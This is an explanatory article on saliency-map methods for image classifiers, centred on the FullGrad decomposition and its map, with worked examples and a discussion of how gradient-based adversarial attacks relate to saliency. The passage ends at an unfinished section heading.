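# Gradient-based saliency maps such as FullGrad, and what they show about image classifiers under adversarial perturbation

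## What saliency maps and adversarial perturbations are

A saliency map is an array the size of an image that scores each pixel's importance to a chosen output of an image classifier. Researchers usually draw it as a heatmap. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, often too small for a person to notice, that makes a classifier assign a different class. Both became research subjects soon after 2012, when a deep neural network called AlexNet won the ImageNet object-recognition contest by a wide margin. Such networks classify well but are hard to inspect. As Bau notes in *Salience Maps* (2024), their layers carry out long computations, and a single pixel means little on its own. A saliency map summarizes such a computation in one picture. Srinivas and Fleuret published FullGrad, one of the later saliency methods, in 2019. It starts from the oldest gradient method, the plain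 derivative.

### From pixels to logits

An image enters a classifier as a list of numbers. A grey-scale picture is a vector $x$ with one intensity per pixel, scaled to lie between 0 and 1; a colour picture has three numbers per pixel. From this vector the network computes one raw score $S_c(x)$ for every class $c$. These raw scores are the logits. A final step, softmax, turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

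$$P_c = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_j \exp S_j}$$

The classifier assigns the class with the highest probability, which is also the class with the highest logit. The sign of the logit difference $S_a - S_b$ therefore determines which of the classes $a$ and $b$ is more probable.

An image classifier turns pixels into logits through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of constants (the bias terms) and applies a simple non-linear function to every resulting number. Carlini and Wagner noted in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) that the most widely used such function was the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, defined as $\max(0, z)$, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

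A ReLU unit is therefore either on or off. When the set of units that are on is fixed, the network only multiplies and adds, so each logit is a linear function of the pixels plus a constant, $S_c(x) = w \cdot x + b$. A linear region is a set of images for which the same units are on. Within a region, $w$ and $b$ are constant, but they can jump at the boundary between regions.

The smallest useful example comes from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. It has one input and one unit:

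$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

The unit is on below $x = 1$, where $f(x) = x$ and the slope is 1, and off above $x = 1$, where $f(x) = 1$ and the slope is 0. The slope is 0 there even though the output is at its maximum, because the output comes entirely from a bias term. FullGrad's main idea is to count such bias terms.

### What a map depends on

*Saliency Maps*, a chapter of an online textbook on interpretable machine learning, defines a saliency method as one that takes an image with $p$ features and returns $p$ relevance scores for output $c$. A map therefore depends on the image, the model and the chosen output. A photograph of a cat beside a dog has one map for "cat" and another for "dog", so a heatmap is incomplete unless the output is stated.

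The most direct way to make a saliency map is to cover part of the image and measure how much the class score falls. Bau describes how Zeiler and Fergus did this in 2014, sliding a small grey square across the image and plotting the fall at each position. The score for "Pomeranian" depended heavily on the dog's face. But the method requires running the network hundreds of times for a single image, and the square is an arbitrary choice of mask. The derivative of the class score with respect to the input gives a value for every pixel in one backward pass.

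Which output to differentiate is less obvious than it looks. Most authors take the logit and not the probability. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, gave a reason while generating images that maximise a class score: a probability can rise merely because the other classes' scores fall. There is also a numerical reason. The derivative of a softmax probability is

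$$\frac{\partial P_c}{\partial x_i} = P_c\left(\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i} - \sum_j P_j \frac{\partial S_j}{\partial x_i}\right)$$

and when $P_c$ is close to 1 the two terms in the bracket nearly cancel. Carlini and Wagner ran into this from the attacker's side. For one objective built on softmax probabilities, they measured an average gradient of about $2^{-20}$ at the original image, against $2^{-1}$ at the nearest adversarial one.

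Using a single logit also has a defect, because a pixel that raises every logit by the same amount has no effect on the classification but still appears bright in each logit's map. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) corrects for this by subtracting the average over all classes from each class's weights. When comparing two classes, it is simpler to differentiate the difference between their logits.

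### Six older methods

**The input-gradient.** Simonyan and colleagues began with a linear model, $S_c(x) = w_c \cdot x + b_c$, where the size of each weight plainly measures the importance of its pixel. A deep network is not linear, but near a given image a first-order Taylor expansion approximates it by a linear function whose weights are the derivatives. So the map is

$$M_i = \left|\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

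with the largest of the three values for a colour pixel. In a ReLU network the approximation is exact until some unit switches. The maps did carry information about where objects are: in the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest, boxes derived from them had a top-5 error of 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, although the network had never seen a box in training. They also looked noisy. And they suffer from saturation, as the one-unit example shows: at $x = 2$ the input-gradient is 0, even though moving the input from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1.

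**Gradient times input.** Multiply each derivative by the pixel's own value:

$$M_i = x_i\,\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}$$

Shrikumar and colleagues interpret this product as a first-order estimate of how much the output would fall if the pixel were set to zero. In a linear model, the estimate is exactly the pixel's contribution to the score. A drawback is that a black pixel, with value 0, can never appear in the map. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, give the example of a black ball on a white background: the map will never highlight the ball, even if the classifier identifies it correctly. They add that some of the sharpness of these maps may come from the photograph itself, since multiplying by the pixel values carries its edges into the map.

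**Integrated Gradients.** Sundararajan and colleagues attacked saturation by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a baseline image $x'$, usually black, to the actual image:

$$M_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

They stated it for an output between 0 and 1, but it also applies to a logit. In the one-unit example, with baseline 0 and input 2, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average slope is one half, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which is the full rise in the output. In general, the scores add up to $S_c(x) - S_c(x')$. This property is called completeness, meaning that the explanation accounts for the whole output, here measured from the baseline. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient evaluations are enough. With a black baseline, however, black pixels still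 score zero, and a different baseline gives a different map. Sundararajan and colleagues also argued that only this method satisfies their axioms, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that others have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. Their paper gives four sets of axioms that only this method satisfies, within a stated class of methods.

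**SmoothGrad.** Smilkov and colleagues suspected that the noise in gradient maps came from the derivative itself, which can swing sharply over tiny distances. They moved an image by random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, too little for a person to see, and the derivative for a single pixel fluctuated strongly along the way while the class stayed correct. Their remedy was to average the gradient over $n$ noisy copies of the image:

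$$M = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{\partial S_c(x + \epsilon_k)}{\partial x}, \qquad \epsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

They recommended noise of 10 to 20% of the pixel range and saw little change beyond 50 samples. In the one-unit example at $x = 2$, with $\sigma = 1$, about 16% of the noisy copies land on the sloping side, so the score is 0.16 instead of 0. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, showed that this signed average is the exact gradient of a blurred version of the model. Averaging absolute values, as some implementations do, loses that property. The signed map therefore correctly describes a slightly different function from the one that classified the image. The evidence in 2017 that the maps were better was that the method's authors had looked at 200 images and found the results more coherent.

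**Guided Backpropagation.** To compute a gradient, a program passes a signal backwards through the layers and sets it to zero at every ReLU unit that was off. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, also set it to zero wherever the signal itself is negative:

$$R^{l} = \mathbf{1}[z^{l} > 0]\;\mathbf{1}[R^{l+1} > 0]\;R^{l+1}$$

Here $z^l$ is the unit's input on the forward pass and $R^{l+1}$ is the signal arriving from the layer above. The rule was meant to keep only what raises the score, and it produces much crisper pictures. These pictures are not gradients, as the method's inventors pointed out. In the one-unit example at $x = 0.5$, the output rises one for one with the input, so the true derivative is 1. But that derivative is the product of two negative factors, and the rule replaces the first with 0, so Guided Backpropagation gives 0.

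**Grad-CAM.** Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, stopped the backward pass before it reached the pixels. The last convolutional layer of an image network produces a stack of small grids, or feature maps, $A^k$, each of which records where in the image some learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM gives every feature map a weight, the average of the logit's derivative over its $Z$ cells, then adds the maps up and discards negative values:

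$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad M = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

This layer is used because it still retains information about position but already responds to things like object parts. The resulting map is blurry, with a grid of 14 by 14 cells for the VGG network in the paper, but it separates cat from dog far better than Guided Backpropagation does. It also located objects more accurately than the input-gradient, with a top-1 error of 56.5% against 61.1% on the same network. Bau remarks that the averaging step works but has no theoretical justification.

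These six methods are still in use. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve methods, including all of these except SmoothGrad.

### Attacks on the prediction

An adversarial perturbation is a vector $\delta$, the same size as the image, for which

$$\arg\max_c S_c(x + \delta) \neq \arg\max_c S_c(x) \quad\text{and}\quad \|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon$$

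with $x + \delta$ still a valid image. The norm sets what counts as small. Carlini and Wagner list the three in common use: $L_0$ counts the altered pixels, $L_2$ is ordinary Euclidean distance, and $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any one value, so that an attacker may alter every pixel but none by more than $\epsilon$. They take none of them to be a perfect measure of what a person would notice. An attack is targeted if it aims at a particular wrong class and untargeted if any wrong class will do.

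The simplest attack is the Fast Gradient Sign Method of Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Let $J(\theta, x, y)$ be the loss that training minimises, for a network with parameters $\theta$ and an image whose correct class is $y$. Then

$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The method moves every pixel up or down by the full $\epsilon$, whichever raises the loss. With $\epsilon = 0.007$, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can represent, it changed how GoogLeNet, a leading network of the day, classified a photograph, from panda to gibbon. This example has been a standard illustration ever since, and the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) reprints it. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the method at $\epsilon = 0.25$ made a 2014 network misclassify 89.4% of the images, with an average confidence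 of 97.6%.

Later attacks mostly take the same step more carefully. The Basic Iterative Method, which Carlini and Wagner credit to Kurakin and colleagues, takes many small steps and clips the total to $\epsilon$; in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) the same group showed that many adversarial images still fool a classifier when it sees them through a phone camera. Projected Gradient Descent, or PGD, adds a random starting point and after every step of size $\alpha$ projects the result ($\Pi$) back onto the allowed set around the original image:

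$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\mathcal{B}_\epsilon(x)}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x^t} J(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

It remains the standard benchmark, according to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025). The Carlini-Wagner attack drops the fixed budget and searches for the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen class $t$, by minimising

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c\cdot\max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} S_i(x+\delta) - S_t(x+\delta),\; -\kappa\Big)$$

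where $c$ balances the two terms and $\kappa$ sets how clearly class $t$ must win. The second term is a logit difference.

### One derivative, two uses

Simonyan and colleagues also interpreted the size of the derivative in their saliency map as showing which pixels need to change least to affect the score most. An attacker can use this information to alter the image, since an attack moves the image along a derivative with respect to its pixels.

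Suppose that the classifier prefers class $a$ to class $b$, and let $g$ be the gradient of the logit difference $S_a - S_b$ with respect to the image. As long as the image stays in one linear region, a perturbation $\delta$ changes this difference by $g \cdot \delta$. Under an $L_\infty$ bound of $\epsilon$, the perturbation that reduces the difference most is $\delta = -\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g)$, which lowers it by $\epsilon\sum_i |g_i|$. The sum $\sum_i |g_i|$ is the total brightness of the absolute-value input-gradient map for the logit difference, counting every colour channel. The fast gradient sign perturbation therefore keeps only the signs of the entries of $g$, while the map keeps only their sizes.

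Some made-up but plausible numbers show why this is so effective. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If the average $|g_i|$ is 0.01, the sum is about 1,505, so $\epsilon = 0.0013$, a third of one step of an 8-bit pixel, is enough to erase a logit difference of 2. Random changes of the same size would typically move the difference by about 0.005. Goodfellow and colleagues explain adversarial examples by this effect, in which negligible changes across many dimensions add up if they all push the same way.

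The attack resembles the map even more closely under other norms. Under $L_2$, the best perturbation is proportional to $g$. Under $L_0$, it concentrates on the pixels with the largest derivatives. One early $L_0$ attack, by Papernot and colleagues, is called the Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack. As Carlini and Wagner describe it, the algorithm computes a map from the logits' gradients, finds the pair of pixels that most raises the target class while lowering the others, changes them, and repeats.

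A gradient map can look noisy and still be faithful to the model. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression, which is a linear model, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. For such a model the fast gradient sign attack is provably the worst possible one, and at $\epsilon = 0.25$ it raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. Yet they judged that the pattern of signs behind the attack did not look to a person as if it had anything to do with 3s and 7s. The derivative reflected exactly what the output depended on, but it wasn't legible to a person.

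### Two meanings of "robust"

Carlini and Wagner use a classifier's "robustness" to mean how hard it is to find adversarial examples close to the original image. Papers on saliency maps use the word in two other senses. Selvaraju and colleagues describe Grad-CAM's maps as "robust to adversarial images", meaning images that have fooled the classifier. Anani and colleagues call attribution methods in general "highly non-robust", meaning that an imperceptible change to the image can alter the map while the classifier's answer stays the same. Both statements can be true of the same method.

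An attack on the prediction changes the class, while an attack on the explanation changes the saliency map without changing the class. Anani and colleagues write the second kind as $f(x) = f(x')$ but $h_f(x) \neq h_f(x')$, for a model $f$ and a saliency method $h$.

In the one-unit network, the predicted class and the input-gradient can change independently. If the class is "yes" whenever the output exceeds 0.5, moving the input from 0.51 to 0.49 changes the class but leaves the gradient at 1. Moving it from 0.99 to 1.01 leaves the class at "yes", while the gradient drops from 1 to 0. In ReLU networks generally, the class changes where a logit difference crosses zero and the input-gradient changes where a unit switches on or off, and these changes need not happen at the same input.

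Whether a saliency map should change when the prediction does depends partly on which output it explains. If the map always explains the predicted class, a successful attack also switches the output being explained from $a$ to $b$, and the map may change for that reason alone. If the output stays fixed and the perturbation stays inside one linear region, the input-gradient does not change at all, so it does not reveal the attack. The gradient is still correct, because the weights in that region are the same for both images and many tiny pixel changes have together moved the image across the decision boundary.

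It is harder to say whether a map should stay the same when the prediction does. A doctor who gets the same diagnosis for two indistinguishable scans, with a different region highlighted in each, has good reason to distrust the highlighting. But the model may respond differently to small changes to one scan than to the other, and a map that hid this difference would be more stable but less faithful to the model.

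## The full-gradient decomposition and the FullGrad map

A linear function of $D$ pixels, $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$, has $D$ weights and one constant. A saliency map has one score for each pixel and none for the constant. Leaving out the constant seems harmless for a single linear function, but in a deep network every unit has its own bias term, and the constant these terms add up to changes from one linear region to the next. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) built FullGrad on this observation in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*. Wang, Zhou and Bilmes (2019), in *Bias Also Matters*, also criticized attribution methods for usually overlooking the bias.

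### Two properties that one map cannot combine

Srinivas and Fleuret start from two everyday ideas of a pixel's importance. They call importance local if changing the pixel changes the output, and global if the pixel supplies a large part of the output. They then give each idea a minimal formal version.

Weak dependence is a local property, defined here for a piecewise linear $f$ with $f(x) = w_i \cdot x + b_i$ on each open connected set $U_i$. A saliency map $S$ has weak dependence if, inside each $U_i$, $S(x)$ is constant and depends only on $w_i$ and $b_i$. The input-gradient has this property because it equals $w_i$. Gradient times input lacks it because it changes with $x$ inside $U_i$.

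Completeness is the global property. It requires a single function $\phi$ such that

$$\phi(S(x), x) = f(x) \quad \text{for every } f \text{ and every } x$$

where $\phi$ really does depend on $S(x)$. In other words, a person who has the image and the map, but not the network, could work out the output. It matters that one $\phi$ serves all networks. If each network could have its own, one could set $\phi$ equal to $f$, ignore the map and declare any map complete, as a referee pointed out in the NeurIPS reviews of *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019). A second version of completeness uses a baseline $x_0$ and asks only for the difference $f(x) - f(x_0)$, given the maps of both images. Integrated Gradients is complete in this second sense.

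Now suppose that a map has both weak dependence and completeness. Take one region $U$ and consider all the linear functions that a network might compute there. By weak dependence, the map is some function $s(w, b)$ that turns $D + 1$ numbers into $D$ scores. If two sets of parameters $(w, b)$ and $(w', b')$ give the same scores $s$, completeness requires

$$w \cdot x + b = \phi(s, x) = w' \cdot x + b' \quad \text{for all } x \in U$$

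Two linear functions that agree on an open set are identical, so $w = w'$ and $b = b'$. Different parameters must therefore give different saliency maps. But no continuous function from $D + 1$ numbers to $D$ numbers gives every input a different output, so no saliency map that varies continuously with the parameters has both properties.

Srinivas and Fleuret argue from the count of parameters that two networks must share a map, but they omit the assumption that the map is continuous, and the argument fails without it. A discontinuous function can encode two real numbers as one by interleaving their digits, and a map built that way would satisfy both definitions. Such a map would be useless as a picture, so the omission has no practical consequence.

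An image and its input-gradient are not enough to recover a model's output. For a one-pixel image, the functions $f(x) = x$ and $g(x) = x + 1$ both have an input-gradient of 1 everywhere, yet at $x = 0.5$ their outputs are 0.5 and 1.5.

The version with a baseline fails for the same reason. Two maps contain $2D$ scores, but the difference $f(x) - f(x_0)$ depends on $2D + 1$ numbers: two sets of $D$ weights and the difference between two constants. Srinivas and Fleuret note that the constants cancel if the image and the baseline lie in the same linear region, and that they are all zero in a network without bias terms, so these two cases are exceptions.

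### Integrated Gradients within one region

Integrated Gradients is complete with a baseline, so it must violate weak dependence. Srinivas and Fleuret show this with a function $f$ of two inputs. When neither input exceeds 1, $f = x_1 + 3x_2$. When both exceed 1, the weights swap and $f = 3x_1 + x_2$. Everywhere else, $f$ is zero.

The baseline is $(0, 0)$. The points $(4,4)$, $(2,2)$ and $(1.5,1.5)$ lie in the region where $f = 3x_1 + x_2$, so at each of them the output is three times as sensitive to $x_1$ as to $x_2$. But the straight path from the baseline first crosses the region where the weights on $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 1 and 3. This region covers the first quarter of the path to $(4,4)$. The average slope for $x_1$ along that path is therefore $\tfrac14 \cdot 1 + \tfrac34 \cdot 3 = 2.5$, and multiplying by the distance of 4 gives a score of 10.

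| Point | Share of path with weights (1, 3) | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 4) | 1/4 | 10 | 6 | 16 |
| (2, 2) | 1/2 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| (1.5, 1.5) | 2/3 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 6 |

The scores always add up to the output, but the ranking of the two inputs reverses as the point moves within one region. Srinivas and Fleuret call this counter-intuitive, which it is if the scores are supposed to measure sensitivity. But the scores correctly describe how the output builds up along the path from the baseline.

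The example has a flaw, which a referee also noticed. The two formulas agree on the diagonal, where both give 4 at $(1,1)$, but elsewhere the function jumps. At $(1, 0.5)$ it equals 2.5, and the slightest increase in $x_1$ drops it to 0. ReLU networks are continuous (*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) notes that they correspond exactly to the continuous piecewise linear functions), so no ReLU network computes this $f$. A repair is easy, though:

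$$g(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + 3x_2 + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - 1)$$

This function has no jumps, and it equals $f$ wherever both inputs are at most 1 or both exceed 1. The paths to the three points run along the diagonal, so Integrated Gradients gives the same six scores for $g$ as for $f$.

### Deriving the decomposition

A ReLU network without bias terms has a useful symmetry. If one multiplies the image by a positive number $k$, every weighted sum in the first layer grows by the factor $k$. Since $\mathrm{ReLU}(kz) = k\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$, the factor passes through to the next layer, and so on up to the logit:

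$$f(kx) = k f(x)$$

Differentiating both sides with respect to $k$ gives $\nabla f(kx) \cdot x = f(x)$, and at $k = 1$ this becomes

$$f(x) = \nabla_x f(x) \cdot x$$

In a ReLU network without biases, gradient times input accounts for the whole logit. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth showed in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) that it also equals Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros, because the gradient is the same along the line from zero to the image. They trained three ImageNet classifiers without biases to measure the loss in accuracy. The top-5 accuracy of ResNet-50 fell from 92.56% to 91.12%, and that of VGG16 from 90.44% to 90.25%. The two methods' scores differed by 94% on average in the ordinary ResNet-50 and coincided in the bias-free one. The impossibility proof does not apply to these networks, since a linear piece without a constant term has only $D$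 parameters.

Most networks do have biases. To keep the symmetry, one scales them along with the image. The first layer then computes $W(kx) + kb = k(Wx + b)$, the factor passes through every later layer as before, and $f(kx; kb) = k f(x; b)$. Differentiating at $k = 1$ gives the central equation of the paper:

$$f(x; b) = \sum_{i=1}^{D} x_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} + \sum_{j=1}^{F} b_j \frac{\partial f}{\partial b_j}$$

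Here $F$ is the number of biases in the network. Srinivas and Fleuret call each product $b_j\,\partial f/\partial b_j$ a bias-gradient. The full-gradients are the $D$ entries of the input-gradient, not multiplied by the image, together with the $F$ bias-gradients. They satisfy weak dependence because the derivatives and the biases are all constant within one linear region. They are also complete, because the dot product of the input-gradient and the image, plus the sum of the bias-gradients, equals the logit. The impossibility proof doesn't rule this out, because it concerns lists of only $D$ numbers.

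The equation holds for more than plain stacks of layers. Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar (2024), in *LibraGrad*, proved that functions with this kind of completeness keep it when they are added together or fed into one another, which covers convolutions, average pooling and skip connections. Max pooling and leaky ReLUs also pass on a factor $k$ unchanged, so the derivation covers them too. The exceptions are images exactly on the boundary between two regions, where the derivative does not exist.

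As a NeurIPS referee pointed out, Shrikumar and colleagues had already treated a bias as one more input in 2016, to show that an older rule-based method reduces to gradient times input. Srinivas and Fleuret's contribution in 2019 was to keep the bias terms and use them as part of the explanation. The equation is easy to check numerically. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) applies it to every class at once and reports a discrepancy of $6 \times 10^{-16}$, which is rounding error. The network has to be in evaluation mode for this check, because dropout switches off random units during training, so two passes through the same network compute different functions.

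### A network small enough to check by hand

The following network has two pixels, two hidden units and two classes, A and B:

$$u_1 = 2x_1 + x_2 - 1, \qquad u_2 = x_1 - 2x_2 + 0.5, \qquad h = \mathrm{ReLU}(u)$$

$$S_A = h_1 + h_2, \qquad S_B = 1.2\,h_1$$

For the image $x = (1, 0.5)$, the hidden units receive $u_1 = 1.5$ and $u_2 = 0.5$. Both are on, so $S_A = 2.0$ and $S_B = 1.8$, and the network chooses A. The input-gradient is $(3, -1)$ for A and $(2.4, 1.2)$ for B. Multiplying by the image and adding the bias-gradients gives the complete account:

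| Term | Logit A | Logit B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel $x_1$ | 3 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| Pixel $x_2$ | −0.5 | 0.6 | −1.1 |
| Bias of unit 1 | −1 | −1.2 | 0.2 |
| Bias of unit 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Total | 2.0 | 1.8 | 0.2 |

The pixel terms alone add up to 2.5 for A and 3.0 for B, so anyone who looked only at gradient times input would wrongly rank B above A. The network chooses A because of its bias terms.

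At the darker image $(0.8, 0.4)$ both units are still on, so the full-gradients for A remain $(3, -1)$ for the pixels and $(-1, 0.5)$ for the biases. Multiplying the pixel gradients by the pixel values and adding the bias terms gives the new logit, $2.4 - 0.4 - 1 + 0.5 = 1.5$.

The full-gradient equation accounts for the logit itself, while Integrated Gradients accounts for the logit's difference from a baseline, a distinction Sarpong and Commey also draw. On an all-black image, unit 2 is on because its bias is positive, so logit A is 0.5. With that image as the baseline, Integrated Gradients gives $x_1$ a score of 2.2 and $x_2$ a score of −0.7 at $(1, 0.5)$. These scores sum to 1.5, the increase in logit A from 0.5 to 2.0.

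A drawback of weak dependence is that the pixel terms can jump at the edge of a region. Unit 2 switches off as $x_2$ rises past 0.75 with $x_1$ held at 1. The pixel terms for A are 3 and −0.74 at $(1, 0.74)$, but 2 and 0.76 at $(1, 0.76)$. The second pixel goes from counting against A to counting for it, although the logit is 1.76 at both points. One of the NeurIPS referees found such jumps unintuitive and therefore doubted whether weak dependence was desirable at all. The doubt is reasonable, but the jump comes from the network's own slope, and a method that smoothed it away would no longer describe the linear function that the network applies to that image.

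### Saturation

The full-gradients also deal with saturation, the case in which a flat output leaves the input-gradient at zero. With its two constants named, the one-unit network from the first section is

$$f(x) = a - \mathrm{ReLU}(b - x), \qquad a = b = 1$$

At $x = 2$, the bias-gradient of $a$ is 1, which is the whole output, and the bias-gradient of $b$ is 0. At $x = 0.5$, the unit is on, and the terms are 0.5 for the pixel, 1 for $a$ and −1 for $b$, which sum to the output of 0.5.

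At $x = 2$, Integrated Gradients instead credits the pixel with the whole output. Srinivas and Fleuret prefer to credit $a$, because the result then doesn't depend on a choice of baseline. That is an advantage, but the full-gradients attribute the output to a number that is the same for every image, and don't show that the output would have been 0 if the pixel had been black.

### Biases that are not called biases

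Many networks contain constants that no programmer labels as biases. The most common source is batch normalisation, a layer that standardises the values in each channel and then rescales them. During training it uses the mean and standard deviation of the current batch of images. Afterwards it uses stored averages $\mu$ and $\sigma$, and with learned parameters $\gamma$ and $\beta$ it computes

$$\gamma\,\frac{z - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta = \frac{\gamma}{\sigma}\,z + \left(\beta - \frac{\gamma\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

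The bracketed term on the right acts as a bias, and the decomposition is exact only if it includes the whole term. Srinivas and Fleuret call such constants implicit biases and found that they were often much larger than the explicit ones.

Grabska-Barwińska (2020), in *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations*, measured how much networks rely on their biases by setting the biases of more than twenty ImageNet classifiers to zero. Five of the six networks without batch normalisation lost less than 1% of accuracy, but removing the biases ruined most of the others. Retraining can reduce this dependence. When she gradually shrank the biases of a ResNet-50 while retraining it, its accuracy fell only from 75.2% to 74.7%.

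Activation functions other than ReLU produce implicit biases too. Srinivas and Fleuret replace a smooth function $\sigma(z)$ by its tangent at the current value:

$$\sigma(z) = \sigma'(z)\,z + b_\sigma, \qquad b_\sigma = \sigma(z) - \sigma'(z)\,z$$

For ReLU the remainder $b_\sigma$ is always zero. For the logistic function $1/(1 + e^{-z})$ it is 0.5 at $z = 0$ and about 0.67 at $z = 2$, so this "bias" changes with the image. The terms still add up to the logit, but only because $b_\sigma$ is defined as whatever the gradient term leaves out. Weak dependence also no longer applies, since a smooth function has no linear regions. The extension is therefore much weaker than the result for ReLU networks. Mehri and colleagues found that the plain equation does not hold in transformers, where attention and some normalisation layers multiply or divide one computed quantity by another.

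### From the full-gradients to one picture

Srinivas and Fleuret wanted a picture as well as an equation, and for convolutional networks they could make one. A convolutional layer slides a set of small filters over its input. Each filter produces one channel, a grid of values $z_i$, and adds the same bias $b$ at every position $i$. The derivative of the logit differs from position to position, so the products $b\,\partial f/\partial z_i$ also form a grid, which one can lay over the image. The FullGrad map combines these grids with gradient times input:

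$$S_f(x) = \psi\big(\nabla_x f(x) \odot x\big) + \sum_{l}\sum_{c \in l} \psi\big(f^b(x)_c\big)$$

Here $f^b(x)_c$ is the grid of bias-gradients for channel $c$ of layer $l$, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and $\psi$ stands for the processing that makes the grids fit together. A program computes the map as follows:

1. Multiply the input-gradient by the image, pixel by pixel.
2. Compute the grid of bias-gradients for every channel of every convolutional layer.
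3. Take the absolute value of every entry.
4. Rescale each grid so that its smallest value becomes 0 and its largest becomes 1.
5. Enlarge each grid to the size of the image by bilinear interpolation, which fills in the new cells with weighted averages of their neighbours.
6. Add all the grids together.

Each step after the first discards something. Without $\psi$, and with the bias terms of any fully connected layers included, the entries would sum exactly to the logit.

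Step 2 drops the fully connected layers because their units have no position in the image. The paper's ImageNet experiments use VGG-16. In the standard version of that network, the three fully connected layers contain 9,192 of the 13,416 bias parameters, so this step leaves out most of them.

Taking absolute values removes the signs, so terms that cancelled in the logit add up in the map. In the two-pixel network, $x_2$ counts against A and for B, but after step 3 it has a positive score in both cases. Srinivas and Fleuret found that a version that kept the signs did better at choosing which pixels to delete to turn a handwritten 8 into a 3. They advise users to choose the processing according to the application.

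In the published formula, the size of a nonzero convolutional bias has no direct effect on the map, because rescaling each channel cancels it. Suppose that the derivatives in one channel are $(0.2, -0.4, 0.1, 0)$. With a bias of 0.5, the absolute bias-gradients are $(0.1, 0.2, 0.05, 0)$, and with a bias of −3 they are $(0.6, 1.2, 0.3, 0)$. Both rescale to $(0.5, 1, 0.25, 0)$, since the same bias multiplies every derivative in the channel. The bias can still affect the map indirectly by switching units on or off. A program that rescaled a whole layer at once would preserve the relative sizes of the biases within that layer, but not between layers.

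This undercuts one of the claims for the method. Srinivas and Fleuret point out that small changes to many biases leave the input-gradient unchanged even when they alter the output, whereas the full-gradients respond to every parameter that affects the output. The full-gradients do have this advantage, but the map made from them by the formula above does not, because a small change to a convolutional bias that does not switch any unit on or off leaves the map unchanged.

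Enlarging the grids adds no information, and summing them hides which layer a bright spot came from. The sum also gives most of the weight to coarse grids, as Grabska-Barwińska pointed out, because deeper layers have smaller grids but more channels. For a 224 by 224 pixel image, the sum in VGG-16 includes 4,224 bias grids and one gradient-times-input grid, and 3,072 of the bias grids are 28 by 28 cells or smaller.

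### The map has neither property

The map is not complete after these steps, as the two-pixel network shows. That network has no convolutional layer, so its map has only the pixel term. For the image $(1, 0.5)$, the absolute values are $(3, 0.5)$ for A and $(2.4, 0.6)$ for B, and both rescale to $(1, 0)$. The two logits therefore have the same image and the same map, but their values are 2.0 and 1.8, so no function $\phi$ of the image and the map could return both.

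Weak dependence fails as well. Logit B depends only on unit 1, and wherever that unit is on, $S_B = 2.4x_1 + 1.2x_2 - 1.2$. At $(1, 0.5)$ the map for B is $(1, 0)$. At $(0.3, 0.8)$ unit 1 is still on and the linear function is the same, but the pixel terms are 0.72 and 0.96, and the map becomes $(0, 1)$. The map changes because step 1 multiplies the gradient by $x$. Leaving out that multiplication would restore weak dependence in this example. More generally, Srinivas and Fleuret say that other ways of combining the terms can satisfy one property or the other, but they prove that none can satisfy both. They describe the FullGrad map as an approximate summary and chose its recipe because it gave the sharpest pictures.

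Some later papers do not distinguish the FullGrad map from the full-gradient decomposition. Sarpong and Commey list FullGrad as exactly complete, with pixel scores that add up to the logit. The full-gradients add up to the logit only if the bias terms are included, and the map's pixel scores do not add up to it. *Visualizing Uncertainty* (2026) uses FullGrad to show where a convolutional network has missing or conflicting evidence, and gives the exact decomposition as a reason for choosing it. The decomposition is a good reason to use the full-gradients themselves, but a weaker reason to trust the map, which discards their signs and sizes.

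### SimpleFullGrad and SmoothFullGrad

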